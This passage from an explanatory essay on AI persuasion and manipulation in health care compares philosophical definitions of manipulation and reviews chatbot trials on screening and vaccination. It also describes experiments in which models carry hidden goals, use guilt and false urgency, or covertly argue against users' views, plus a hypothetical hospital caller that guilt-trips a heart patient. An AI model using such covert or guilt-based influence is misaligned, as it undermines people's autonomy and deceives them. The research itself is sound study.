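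Coercion leaves a person's reasoning intact. If the man gives in to the threat, it is because he understands that he needs the visits. In Susser and colleagues' words, a coerced person feels used, while a manipulated person feels played. If the caller had no power to end the visits, the man would be giving in because of a false belief about his options, which they would class as deception used to manipulate him.

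The nudge relies on people's tendency to go along with an existing arrangement. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, give the example of a cafeteria that puts some foods at eye level. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. The caller tells the man about the booking, so this nudge is not hidden.

Susser and colleagues use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion, while *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both rational persuasion and manipulation. A company that advertises a "persuasive" chatbot could mean either. Real conversations also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their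 body.

### Theories of manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists charm, exaggeration, guilt and induced emotion among the tactics people might try when reasons have failed. Philosophers disagree about what such tactics have in common.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on someone's decisions. A gruesome picture on a cigarette packet isn't hidden influence, because smokers can tell roughly who put it there and why, even if they know nothing about the psychology of disgust. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. Manipulators often target a person's particular weaknesses, which makes them more effective, but on their account influence only has to be intentionally hidden to count as manipulation.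 Manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices for reasons one can endorse. A manipulated person thinks a decision is their own when someone else has secretly steered it.

In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle treats beliefs, desires and emotions as levers that a manipulator can adjust. Ideally, beliefs are true, desires are for things we have reason to want, and emotions fit the situation. A manipulator moves one of these away from what he takes to be the ideal. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle describes manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. This covers pressure as well as trickery, because someone who gives in to nagging against their better judgement is also making a mistake. El-Sayed and colleagues, citing Noggle, call manipulation a pro tanto wrong, meaning that its failure to respect the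 person's autonomy always counts against it but can be outweighed by other considerations.

Susser and colleagues argue against Noggle with two stories about someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of her until she has one. On Noggle's account this looks like manipulation, because they made her want something she had reason to avoid. Susser and colleagues disagree, because she could see what they were doing. In the second, other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because the friends hid their plan, even though they did not lead her into a mistake. That verdict is hard to accept if the articles were accurate. She might resent the plotting, but she got relevant reasons and could weigh them like any others.

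Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. If it did, a car salesman's appeal to a buyer's pride would stop being manipulation as soon as the buyer saw through it, although the salesman had done nothing differently. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this, because they also speak of "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Klenk's alternative is to define manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they:

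- aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- do not care whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing so.

A careless influencer in this sense may choose words with great skill, but chooses them because they work. Klenk worries about manipulation because it often leaves people uninformed about matters that concern their own lives. He doesn't treat it as wrong by definition, and suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly.

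The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby doubts that classifying an influence can settle whether it is permissible. In "Between Reason and Coercion" (2012), she proposes replacing the label "manipulation" in health care with "nonargumentative influence", which has two types. Reason-bypassing influence works outside a person's awareness and evaluation. Reason-countering influence stirs emotions or desires that the person is aware of but that go against their considered judgement. Neither type is automatically wrong, so she asks how the influence affects the patient's autonomy and what relationship the patient has with whoever exerts it. A hospital that has just treated a man for heart failure owes him more candour than a stranger selling vitamins does, so the same remark might be worse coming from the hospital.

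### Four hard cases

These accounts agree about the lie in the table but not about subtler tactics. Suppose the hospital's caller did one of the following:

1. It gives the man a true but frightening statistic: "One in four people with your condition is back in hospital within a month."
2. It accurately describes three benefits of the tablet but leaves out the risk of falling at night and the possibility of an earlier dose.
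3. It speaks in a comforting tone, which the hospital chose after a trial in which more patients kept taking their medicines when they heard that voice.
4. It announces an emotional appeal: "I'm going to appeal to your feelings now. Think of your granddaughter's wedding."

Whether each is manipulation depends on the account and on further facts:

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Mistake (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
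|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening statistic | No, if he can tell why he is hearing it | Yes, if it makes him more afraid than the danger warrants | Yes, if the hospital cared only that it frightens people |
| Selected facts | Yes, if he thinks he is hearing the whole picture | Yes, if he misjudges the choice as a result | Not necessarily |
| Comforting tone | Yes, if he cannot tell that it is there to raise compliance | Yes, if it makes him trust the caller too much | Yes, if the hospital cared only that it works |
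| Announced appeal | No | Yes, if it exaggerates what is at stake or wears him down | Yes, if the hospital cared only that it works |

The statistic is true, but it does not answer the man's question. Suppose that 25 in 100 patients who take the tablet return to hospital within a month, compared with 35 in 100 who stop. The decision depends on the difference of ten, but a patient who hears only "one in four" may think that stopping causes all of those returns. Giving him both numbers would still frighten him, but he would be afraid of the risk that stopping adds. Noggle's account explains this best, because fear can be a reasonable response to danger and the fault lies in exaggerating the danger.

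**The selection of facts** exposes a gap in Klenk's definition, which depends on whether the method shows the man reasons for doing what the hospital wants. A careful account of three real benefits does show him such reasons, even though the caller has hidden the reasons against. This still seems clearly manipulative, so the definition probably needs to cover reasons against as well as reasons for. Doctors face a milder version when they choose between telling a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation and telling her that 10 in 100 die. Blumenthal-Barby uses this kind of framing as one of her main examples. Her questions would also count against the hospital's selection of facts, because it keeps the man from considering an earlier dose and because he expects the hospital to mention one.

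**The comforting tone** is harder to judge. A gentle voice may help a frightened man think more clearly and correct a mistake. But it misleads him if it makes him assume that the caller knows more than it does, or that its only purpose is to comfort him. On Klenk's account, whether the tone is manipulative depends on why the hospital chose it. A nurse may speak gently to help a patient understand her explanation, but a hospital that compared voices only by how many patients complied has not shown any interest in whether they understood. Klenk accepts that his definition also covers much ordinary selling, since he does not think all manipulation is wrong.

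The accounts disagree most sharply about emotional appeals that people recognize as attempts to influence them. Susser and colleagues argue that people who know someone is trying to make them feel guilty aren't being manipulated. If they can't resist, they have been coerced, and if they can resist but give in, they have simply acted on a bad reason. Klenk replies with an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes there. She feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. Even if she knows exactly what he is doing, it still seems natural to say that he manipulated her.

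Klenk's argument is stronger. The companion apps' replies to a goodbye kept people talking even when the replies openly urged them to stay. Knowing about pressure gives a person a chance to resist it but doesn't remove it. An appeal to the wedding can still be proper, however. If the man would hate to miss it and hadn't connected it with his tablet, reminding him once gives him a reason. Repeating the reminder whenever he mentions his broken nights gives him no new reason and stops him from discussing his own reasons.

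Klenk argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) that the choice between definitions has practical consequences for developers. A developer who tested only for hidden influence would approve a caller that told people it was guilt-tripping them. One who tested only for false statements would also approve the caller that left out the earlier dose.

### Manipulation without intention

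These definitions assume a manipulator with aims. Susser and colleagues require that someone intends to hide the influence, and Klenk requires an aim to change what a person does, thinks or feels. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as centred on what the influencer intends. Philosophers dispute whether language models have intentions, so it isn't obvious that a chatbot can manipulate anyone.

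The deployer's intention is sometimes enough to make persuasion manipulative. If the hospital instructs the caller to bring up family whenever a patient hesitates, the hospital is manipulating patients through the caller, just as it could through a letter.

But suppose the hospital's instructions say only to keep patients on their medicines, and the model brings up the wedding on its own. Nobody at the hospital planned a guilt trip, yet Klenk's account may still apply to the hospital, because it requires only indifference to the method. For a health app that sends reminders to meditate, his test is whether the designers would have sent the reminders even if these gave users no reason to meditate. If so, perhaps because they only wanted people to use the app more, the reminders are manipulative. The same test applies to a hospital that picks whichever caller produces the best compliance figures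 and never looks at how the caller gets them.

Klenk also suspects that machines may be unable to aim at showing people reasons, since he wrote in 2021 that most AI systems could not even comprehend causality. If this inability made their influence manipulative, a chatbot's accurate explanation of a diuretic would be as manipulative as a guilt trip. Current chatbots can explain why a treatment is needed and answer objections to it. Some of their replies give people reasons and others do not, whether or not the chatbots aim at anything, and a useful definition of manipulation has to distinguish between these replies.

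Another possibility is to treat the training process as a substitute for intention. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever patients renew their prescriptions. If replies that make patients feel guilty raise renewals, training will make those replies more common, even if nobody thought of using guilt. Natural selection can similarly lead a harmless fly to look like a wasp. Birds avoid the fly because they mistake it for a wasp, though the fly intends nothing. Zachary Kenton and colleagues adapted a definition of deception from research on animal signals, which requires that the response benefit the sender. They suggested that an AI system's training objective could be used to identify what counts as a benefit to the system. This works for the model trained on renewals, but a model can also mislead people in ways its training never rewarded.

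In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) defines both terms by their effects on the listener rather than by the speaker's intention. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning that they have been given all the relevant publicly available information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices. Neither definition requires the influence to be hidden.

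Suppose the man thinks stopping the tablet has a 30% chance of putting him back in hospital, but would say 60% if he had full information and time to think. A call that raises his estimate to 50% brings him closer to 60% and is not deceptive. A call that frightens him into saying 95% leaves him 35 points off instead of 30, so it is deceptive even if every sentence was true.

Tarsney's standard is the listener's own informed judgement, rather than the truth or the listener's good, because he wants to prevent paternalism. Otherwise, a developer could justify concealing a vaccine's side effects to promote a well-founded belief that vaccines are safe, or exaggerating the short-term benefits of exercise to get people moving. He thinks AI systems should not make such decisions for people, because developers or regulators would in effect be imposing their own values.

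The definition is difficult to apply directly. An evaluator would have to find out what many people believed before talking to the model, what they believed afterwards, and what they would conclude after looking into the matter properly. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements, and requiring AI-written content to include the prompt that produced it. A patient or auditor could then see whether the hospital had told the model to use guilt trips, but not whether the model had learned to use them in training.

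A second problem is that the definition depends only on the outcome. If the man would choose to keep taking the tablet after full reflection, guilt-tripping him into taking it is not manipulative in Tarsney's sense. The lie about the cardiologist would be deceptive about who had read his notes, but not manipulative about the tablet. Tarsney focuses on outcomes deliberately, partly because people can make wise choices without deliberating, for instance by trusting a reliable adviser. His definition is well suited to finding systems that lead people to choices they would reject on reflection, but it doesn't cover the complaint of a patient who says, "I'd have agreed if you had just told me."

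It also doesn't settle who is to blame. A hospital that failed to foresee the guilt trips may only have been negligent. But if it then reads the transcripts and leaves the caller running because fewer patients are having to come back, it has chosen the method and now has the intention that the model may lack.

### When a manipulated patient gets better

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates two ways in which manipulation can harm people. Process harm occurs when an influence subverts someone's reasoning, and outcome harm occurs when the resulting change in belief or behaviour is bad for that person. On this definition, manipulation always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm too. El-Sayed and colleagues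 give the example of someone who is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Akbulut and colleagues count a model's manipulative remarks and separately record whether people change their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the remarks did not consistently predict whether the model succeeded in changing people's beliefs or behaviour, so neither measurement can replace the other.

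Suppose the guilt trip works, and the man keeps taking his tablet and stays out of hospital. Susser and colleagues would still say that the hospital had wronged him if it hid what it was doing, because the deeper harm is to his autonomy, not his health. On Noggle's view, the good result might outweigh the wrong but wouldn't remove it. By Tarsney's definition, he would not have been manipulated if he would have endorsed the choice on reflection.

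His recovery does not show that the method was good for him, either. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation is bad for people's welfare because it replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who are likely to lack critical information. The man knows how exhausted he is and how dark the landing is at night. If guilt makes him drop the subject, the hospital may never learn that he nearly fell on Tuesday, and so never suggest an earlier dose. He stayed well partly by luck, and another patient given the same script may fall and break a hip.

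The benefit may also be short-lived. Guilt about a wedding may fade once the wedding is over, but if he understands why he needs the tablet, he can still act on that reason in six months, when nobody is calling him. If he finds out how the hospital got him to comply, he may stop answering its calls, including one about a dangerous symptom.

A good outcome can sometimes justify manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that it might be justified to save a kidnapping victim, but they insist that the harm to autonomy remains and has to be weighed against the benefit. Most people would probably also forgive a nurse who manipulated a confused patient into putting down a lethal dose of pills. The heart-failure call is not an emergency like these. The caller could have explained the tablet and offered to ask a nurse about the timing, and the hospital can hardly claim that guilt was necessary if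 the caller never tried that.

Process harm is also easier to look for before a model is released. A developer can examine how the model talks to people, but may have to wait months to learn whether patients are better off, and even then may not know why. A rule like the European Union's ban, which applies only when manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm, would probably not protect the man who made it to the wedding.

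## How far AI changes health beliefs and behaviour

In the example above, guilt kept a man taking his tablet, but it is less certain how easily AI changes real patients' decisions. Most health trials have asked people about their intentions within minutes of their reading a message or chatting with a model, and few have checked what they did later. The largest and longest experiments are about politics, so some claims about health assume that people respond to AI about their own health much as they do about politics.

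### Intentions to have bowel screening

Doctors can look for early bowel cancer with a stool test done at home or a colonoscopy, which examines the bowel with a camera. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recruited 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never had either test or were unsure whether they had, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group read a short story unrelated to screening, another read an expert summary for patients from a medical journal, and a third read a single message that GPT-4.1 had tailored to their age, gender and other details. The fourth talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot instructed to use motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people put their own reasons for change into words. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on the task.

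Participants rated how likely they were to have each test within a year, from 0 to 100, both before and afterwards. The average rating for the stool test started at 32. Compared with the short story, the chatbot raised it by 13.8 points, the single AI message by 12.9 and the expert summary by 7.5. All three also raised intentions to have a colonoscopy, but the AI versions raised them no more than the expert summary did.

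The trial did not measure how many participants went on to have a test, so a 13-point rise in the average rating does not mean that 13% more people had one. If 100 people each moved from 32 to 45, the average would rise by 13 points, but possibly none of them would be keen enough to order a kit. It would rise by the same amount if 13 people moved from 0 to 100 and the other 87 didn't move, and there might then be 13 extra tests. Even a rating of 100 is only a prediction by someone who has just read why screening is a good idea and can guess what the researchers hope to hear.

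People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single message, with no detectable benefit. The two may still differ in effectiveness, because the results for the stool test are compatible with the chatbot being anywhere from 3 points worse to almost 5 points better. Participants also knew that the chatbot was an AI, while nobody told readers of the single message who had written it. The chatbot also didn't do much motivational interviewing. It taught facts in 65% of its turns and asked about feelings in 22%.

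The single messages relied more on social pressure than on evidence. Sehgal and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the tactics in them from 0 to 3. Appeals to social norms, mainly family responsibility and the example of others, averaged 2.06, compared with 1.41 for factual information. Two clinicians checked a sample of the AI's output and found all of it accurate. But none of the materials changed how much weight people gave to 13 common reasons for putting off screening. The messages apparently made people keener to be screened without settling their objections, which is one reason to doubt that they would still be keen when a kit arrived in the post.

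### Vaccine trials and completed behaviour

A trial of chatbot conversations about vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, did follow participants up. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had a child old enough for the vaccine but, as far as they knew, not yet vaccinated. One group received no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading their government's leaflet. Two more groups talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for holding back and instructions to encourage vaccination. The chatbot wrote in its usual style for one of these groups and in short, conversational replies for the other.

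The leaflet did at least as well as either chatbot. Compared with no message, the leaflet raised parents' intentions to vaccinate their child by 0.53 standard deviations, the usual chatbot by 0.48 and the conversational one by 0.33 (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). After 45 days, the leaflet still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had a detectable one. Parents in the leaflet and chatbot groups were no more likely than those who received no message to report that their child had gone to get the vaccine.

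A larger share of parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. Of the 648 parents in the two chatbot groups, 72 began the session but never gave a rating afterwards, compared with 9 of the 325 in the leaflet group. A health service that replaced its leaflet with a chatbot might therefore reach fewer parents, even if those who stayed found the chatbot just as convincing.

A larger trial in China found a change in behaviour. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province to either a purpose-built vaccine chatbot for two weeks or existing local vaccine promotion. The analysis covered 2,671 parents of girls mostly aged 12 to 15. In the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. That is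 roughly one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents.

Most of these were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group had received the vaccine by the end of the two weeks, and some of the 75 booked appointments may not have been kept. The effect on seeking advice was much bigger, with 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group consulting a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the comparison group. Parents in the chatbot group also scored 0.7 points higher on a ten-point test of knowledge about HPV, after adjusting for each group's starting score.

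The chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate, and willingness fell by three or four percentage points in both groups. The Chinese trial therefore changed behaviour without raising stated willingness, whereas the trial in the English-speaking countries changed intentions but not behaviour. The most likely explanation is that the two trials reached different kinds of parents. More than 70% of the Chinese parents were already willing at the start but had not acted, and they had to pay for the vaccine themselves. Many of them asked the chatbot practical questions about eligibility, cost and where to go. The parents in the other trial started with an average intention of 27 out of 100. Helping willing parents make an appointment is easier than persuading reluctant ones, and it hardly counts as persuasion.

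The Chinese result also doesn't show that AI was responsible, because the comparison group got no leaflet or reminder, and most parents used the chatbot only once or twice, for about three minutes at a time. Sehgal and colleagues cite two other Chinese trials in which chatbots increased uptake, one of pneumococcal vaccination and the other of HIV self-testing. Those chatbots were part of a health service and relied at least partly on fixed rules. A well-timed text message with a booking link might have had much of the same effect.

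### Hidden goals and fictitious supplements

In all these trials the chatbot encouraged something that doctors recommend. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose distinction between process harm and outcome harm appears above, also tested a model with a concealed goal unrelated to the user's interests. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, divided between public policy, finance and health.

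The 3,189 people in the health experiments thought they were testing a health platform. They chose a concern (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and read about two supplements invented for the study. One was stronger but carried more risk of side effects, and the other was milder and safer. Participants marked their preference from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five messages with the model or turned over cards with reviews, supposedly from a focus group, that praised one supplement and criticised the other.

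The model always had a secret instruction to promote one of the two. In one version, it was also instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In the other, it was instructed not to deceive anyone or make things up. The table shows the share of people whose preference changed in the direction the model or cards were pushing. A belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint of the scale, and "strengthened" if someone who already leaned that way, or was neutral, moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

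| Outcome in the health experiments | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a hidden goal | Printed cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial of the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Asked to consult a health adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |

The model told to manipulate flipped significantly more beliefs than the cards did, but it did not strengthen more. The model with only a hidden goal strengthened significantly fewer beliefs than the cards did. It also flipped beliefs at a lower rate, but that difference could be due to chance. Neither version made people significantly more likely to spend money or seek advice.

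The same model did far better in finance, where people divided an imaginary sum between two funds. There the cards flipped 35% of beliefs, compared with 65% for the model told to manipulate and 62% for the one with only a hidden goal. Both versions also made people more likely to stake real bonus money on their choice. The experiments don't show that people are harder to manipulate about their health. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they read like other customers' experiences, so the model was compared against a higher baseline. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be a side effect of its safety training, and a supplement company could choose a less repetitive model.

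Giving up part of a small bonus for a few days' supply of an unfamiliar supplement is a much smaller decision than stopping a heart medicine. People had no history with these supplements and little reason to prefer one, so their preferences should have been easy to change. In the health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than British or American participants to commit money or ask for advice, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

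### Why counting manipulative cues does not predict success

Developers could test a model for manipulation before release by counting the manipulative cues in its replies. Akbulut and colleagues did this with a second model as the judge, but only for conversations about public policy, the only topic on which they had checked the judge's accuracy. Nobody knows how often the health model used such cues, or whether they explain why it flipped more beliefs when instructed to use them.

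In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue when the instructions asked for them, and 8.8% when they didn't. If people changed their minds because of the cues, the version instructed to use them should have been much more successful. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but the difference between the two versions was not significant.

People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned another group or cast doubt on what they heard from the media and people around them. These opposite results may be part of the reason a total count of cues predicts little. The correlations also don't show causation, since a model may appeal to guilt because a person is already resisting. The judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder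 set.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores from existing tests for manipulative language were mostly unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved after getting everyday advice from an AI. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and United Kingdom asked GPT-4o questions about money, work, privacy, relationships or health. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive. For example, someone who asked whether mental health apps help people might get a model that was trying to sell paid ones. The researchers ran several tests on the transcripts and compared the scores with each person's change in belief. Only a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall correlated with the size of the change, and only weakly (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

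A transcript full of guilt trips is good evidence of how a model treats people, but it doesn't reliably show how much the model changes their minds. A bigger worry for anyone auditing a health chatbot is that it may change a user's beliefs a lot even when the transcript passes every test for manipulative language.

### AI against human persuaders

Research published up to spring 2025 suggested that AI systems and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

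Results varied widely between the studies behind that average, and it is weak evidence about health. Only four of the 12 comparisons concerned health, and all four tested single written messages by GPT-3 or GPT-4. In two of them, readers rated how effective a pro-vaccination message seemed, not whether it persuaded them. In a statistical model that combined subject, type of conversation and AI system, AI appeared to do better on health than on politics. But GPT-3 also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe and probably a result of fitting too many factors to 12 data points.

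With newer models and longer conversations, AI has become more persuasive than humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the United Kingdom discussed policy questions by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to change their view. Compared with a chat about something neutral, AI moved people's agreement by about 14 points out of 100. Members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Further coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve their results.

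The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims a group made was closely correlated with how persuasive it was.

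False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were hardly any more likely to think a persuader was lying when it made more of them. In the experiments on over-trust described earlier, readers had similar trouble telling good medical answers from bad ones. If the same holds for persuasion about health, a caller that confidently made a dozen false claims about diuretics could be as convincing as one that made a dozen accurate ones. No health trial here has tested this, because researchers can't ethically give patients false medical claims to see whether they believe them.

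The health trials don't clearly show that more information persuades better. In the vaccine trial, a leaflet of fewer than 700 words did at least as well as a chatbot that wrote about 820, and in the screening trial the longer conversation had no detectable advantage. Information may help more in policy arguments, possibly because people raise objections that a quick, well-informed opponent can answer. Someone putting off a colonoscopy may already know the arguments and simply dread the procedure.

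Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21p more on average, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7p more. The money was real, but giving away part of £1 on the spot is much less demanding than taking a tablet every day for years.

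When the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a measurable effect on a new decision to donate. A short-lived effect may be enough for a one-off choice such as booking a scan this week, but it probably isn't enough for taking a long-term medicine, unless the system keeps calling the patient.

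All these persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. People may give more weight to a message from their own doctor or hospital, so the results could understate how much a hospital's caller can persuade patients. They could also overstate it, because the participants had signed up for a conversation, whereas a patient can hang up.

### Covert influence in everyday use

In these experiments, researchers arranged the persuasive conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial product, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against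 the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a model that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert influence moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is so uncertain that the true effect on votes could be zero.

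Covert influence did little partly because it was rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. A typical covert conversation included 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

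People who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to feel that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting a bigger effect would have to argue more openly, which would make it easier to catch.

These findings are only partly reassuring about health. Basic income rarely comes up in conversation, but people who ask a chatbot about insomnia have already raised the subject, so a model instructed to favour a sponsor's sleep tablet would always have an opportunity to promote it. Many users also have no settled opinion about sleep tablets to defend. In this experiment, however, the third of users whose earlier chats offered the most chances for persuasion received more than twice as many covert arguments as the third whose chats offered the fewest, yet their views moved no further.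 In the DeepMind supplement experiment, the closest test in health, a model that pursued a hidden goal throughout the conversation, but had no instructions to manipulate, did no better than a set of cards.

The heart-failure call is more like the open conversation, because it is only about one tablet and the man can tell what the caller wants him to do. A large immediate effect on his intentions is therefore plausible, but the 21-point figure comes from a question about government payments. The health trials are a better guide, and they found smaller advantages over ordinary printed information, or none.

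### Whether an AI label weakens the message

The evidence suggests that people mostly don't discount a message when they know an AI wrote it, so telling them probably does little to protect them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read messages about public policies with a label naming an AI as the author, a label naming a human, or no label. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

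This experiment was about policy, and its non-significant result cannot rule out a small effect. But the result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that an AI label did not reduce the influence of advice about a quarrel. In the bowel screening trial, people knew they were talking to an AI and their intentions still rose by 13.8 points, though the trial did not compare them with people who thought the chatbot was human.

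The experiments on simulated empathy showed that labels do make a sympathetic reply seem less empathetic. A patient who learns that the caller is an AI may therefore find it colder and still follow its advice. The labels in these experiments also identified only the author and not what the author was trying to achieve, which may matter more. Velez and colleagues cite research in which a model persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A label disclosing the aim of the heart-failure call would tell the man that the hospital has instructed the caller to keep him on his tablets. No trial described here has tested such a label on patients.

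## Consent to being influenced, for patients and for the public

The hospital could use a label to tell the man with heart failure that it wants him to keep taking his tablet. Before its AI system first calls him, it could also ask whether he wants the system to try to change his mind if he ever thinks of stopping. If he agrees, some persuasion that would otherwise wrong him may become acceptable. How much persuasion becomes acceptable depends on who asked him and what he thought he was agreeing to.

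### Autonomy and two kinds of consent

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the field's standard textbook, treats a choice as autonomous if a person makes it intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and no patient has either completely, so a choice only has to be autonomous enough. Under their principle of respect for autonomy, clinicians should both respect and support autonomous decisions. The hospital respects the man's autonomy by leaving him free to stop his tablet, and supports it by telling him that taking it earlier might let him sleep.

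Paternalism means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's own good. The hospital is being paternalistic if it uses guilt to keep the man taking his tablet because it wants him to stay well. Using guilt to sell him a supplement would be exploitation rather than paternalism.

Consent to treatment allows someone to do something to the patient, such as inject a drug. Influence comes earlier and affects whether the patient agrees. If a guilt trip made a patient agree, the hospital cannot use that agreement to justify the guilt trip. Permission to influence someone therefore has to come before the influence starts.

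Doctors seldom ask patients or families for permission to influence them. *Ethical Considerations if Doctors Persuade Patients* (Kusterbeck, 2025) describes a study of 70 meetings between families and doctors in a children's intensive care unit. The doctors nudged the family in 63 of them, most often by stressing the benefits of following their recommendation. Some of this is unavoidable, because a doctor has to mention one option first, and asking permission for every choice of emphasis would be absurd. The case for asking is stronger when the influence is deliberate and sustained, as when a hospital instructs an AI system to keep patients on their medicines.

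### The argument from consent

The argument that patients can permit an AI system to persuade them runs as follows:

1. Valid consent can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person.
2. Patients can learn in general terms how a system will try to influence them.
3. They can therefore permit the system to influence them in those ways.

Consent to being influenced is usually compared to consent to surgery. Cutting someone open without consent is assault, but a patient who agrees to an operation permits every incision it involves without approving each one. In *Choosing how to decide*, Abernethy (2026) applies this to doctors who help dying patients choose between treatments. Abernethy argues that if a patient has agreed to that kind of help and knows what techniques it involves, the doctor may use ones that would otherwise be undue influence. Hypnosis is a closer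 comparison because it bypasses a person's reasoning and people can still agree to it.

Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, also use the example of hypnosis, and point out that people can agree to it without knowing exactly what the hypnotist will do. They add that consent makes manipulation less wrong but it is still manipulation, much as a boxer who agrees to a fight still gets hit.

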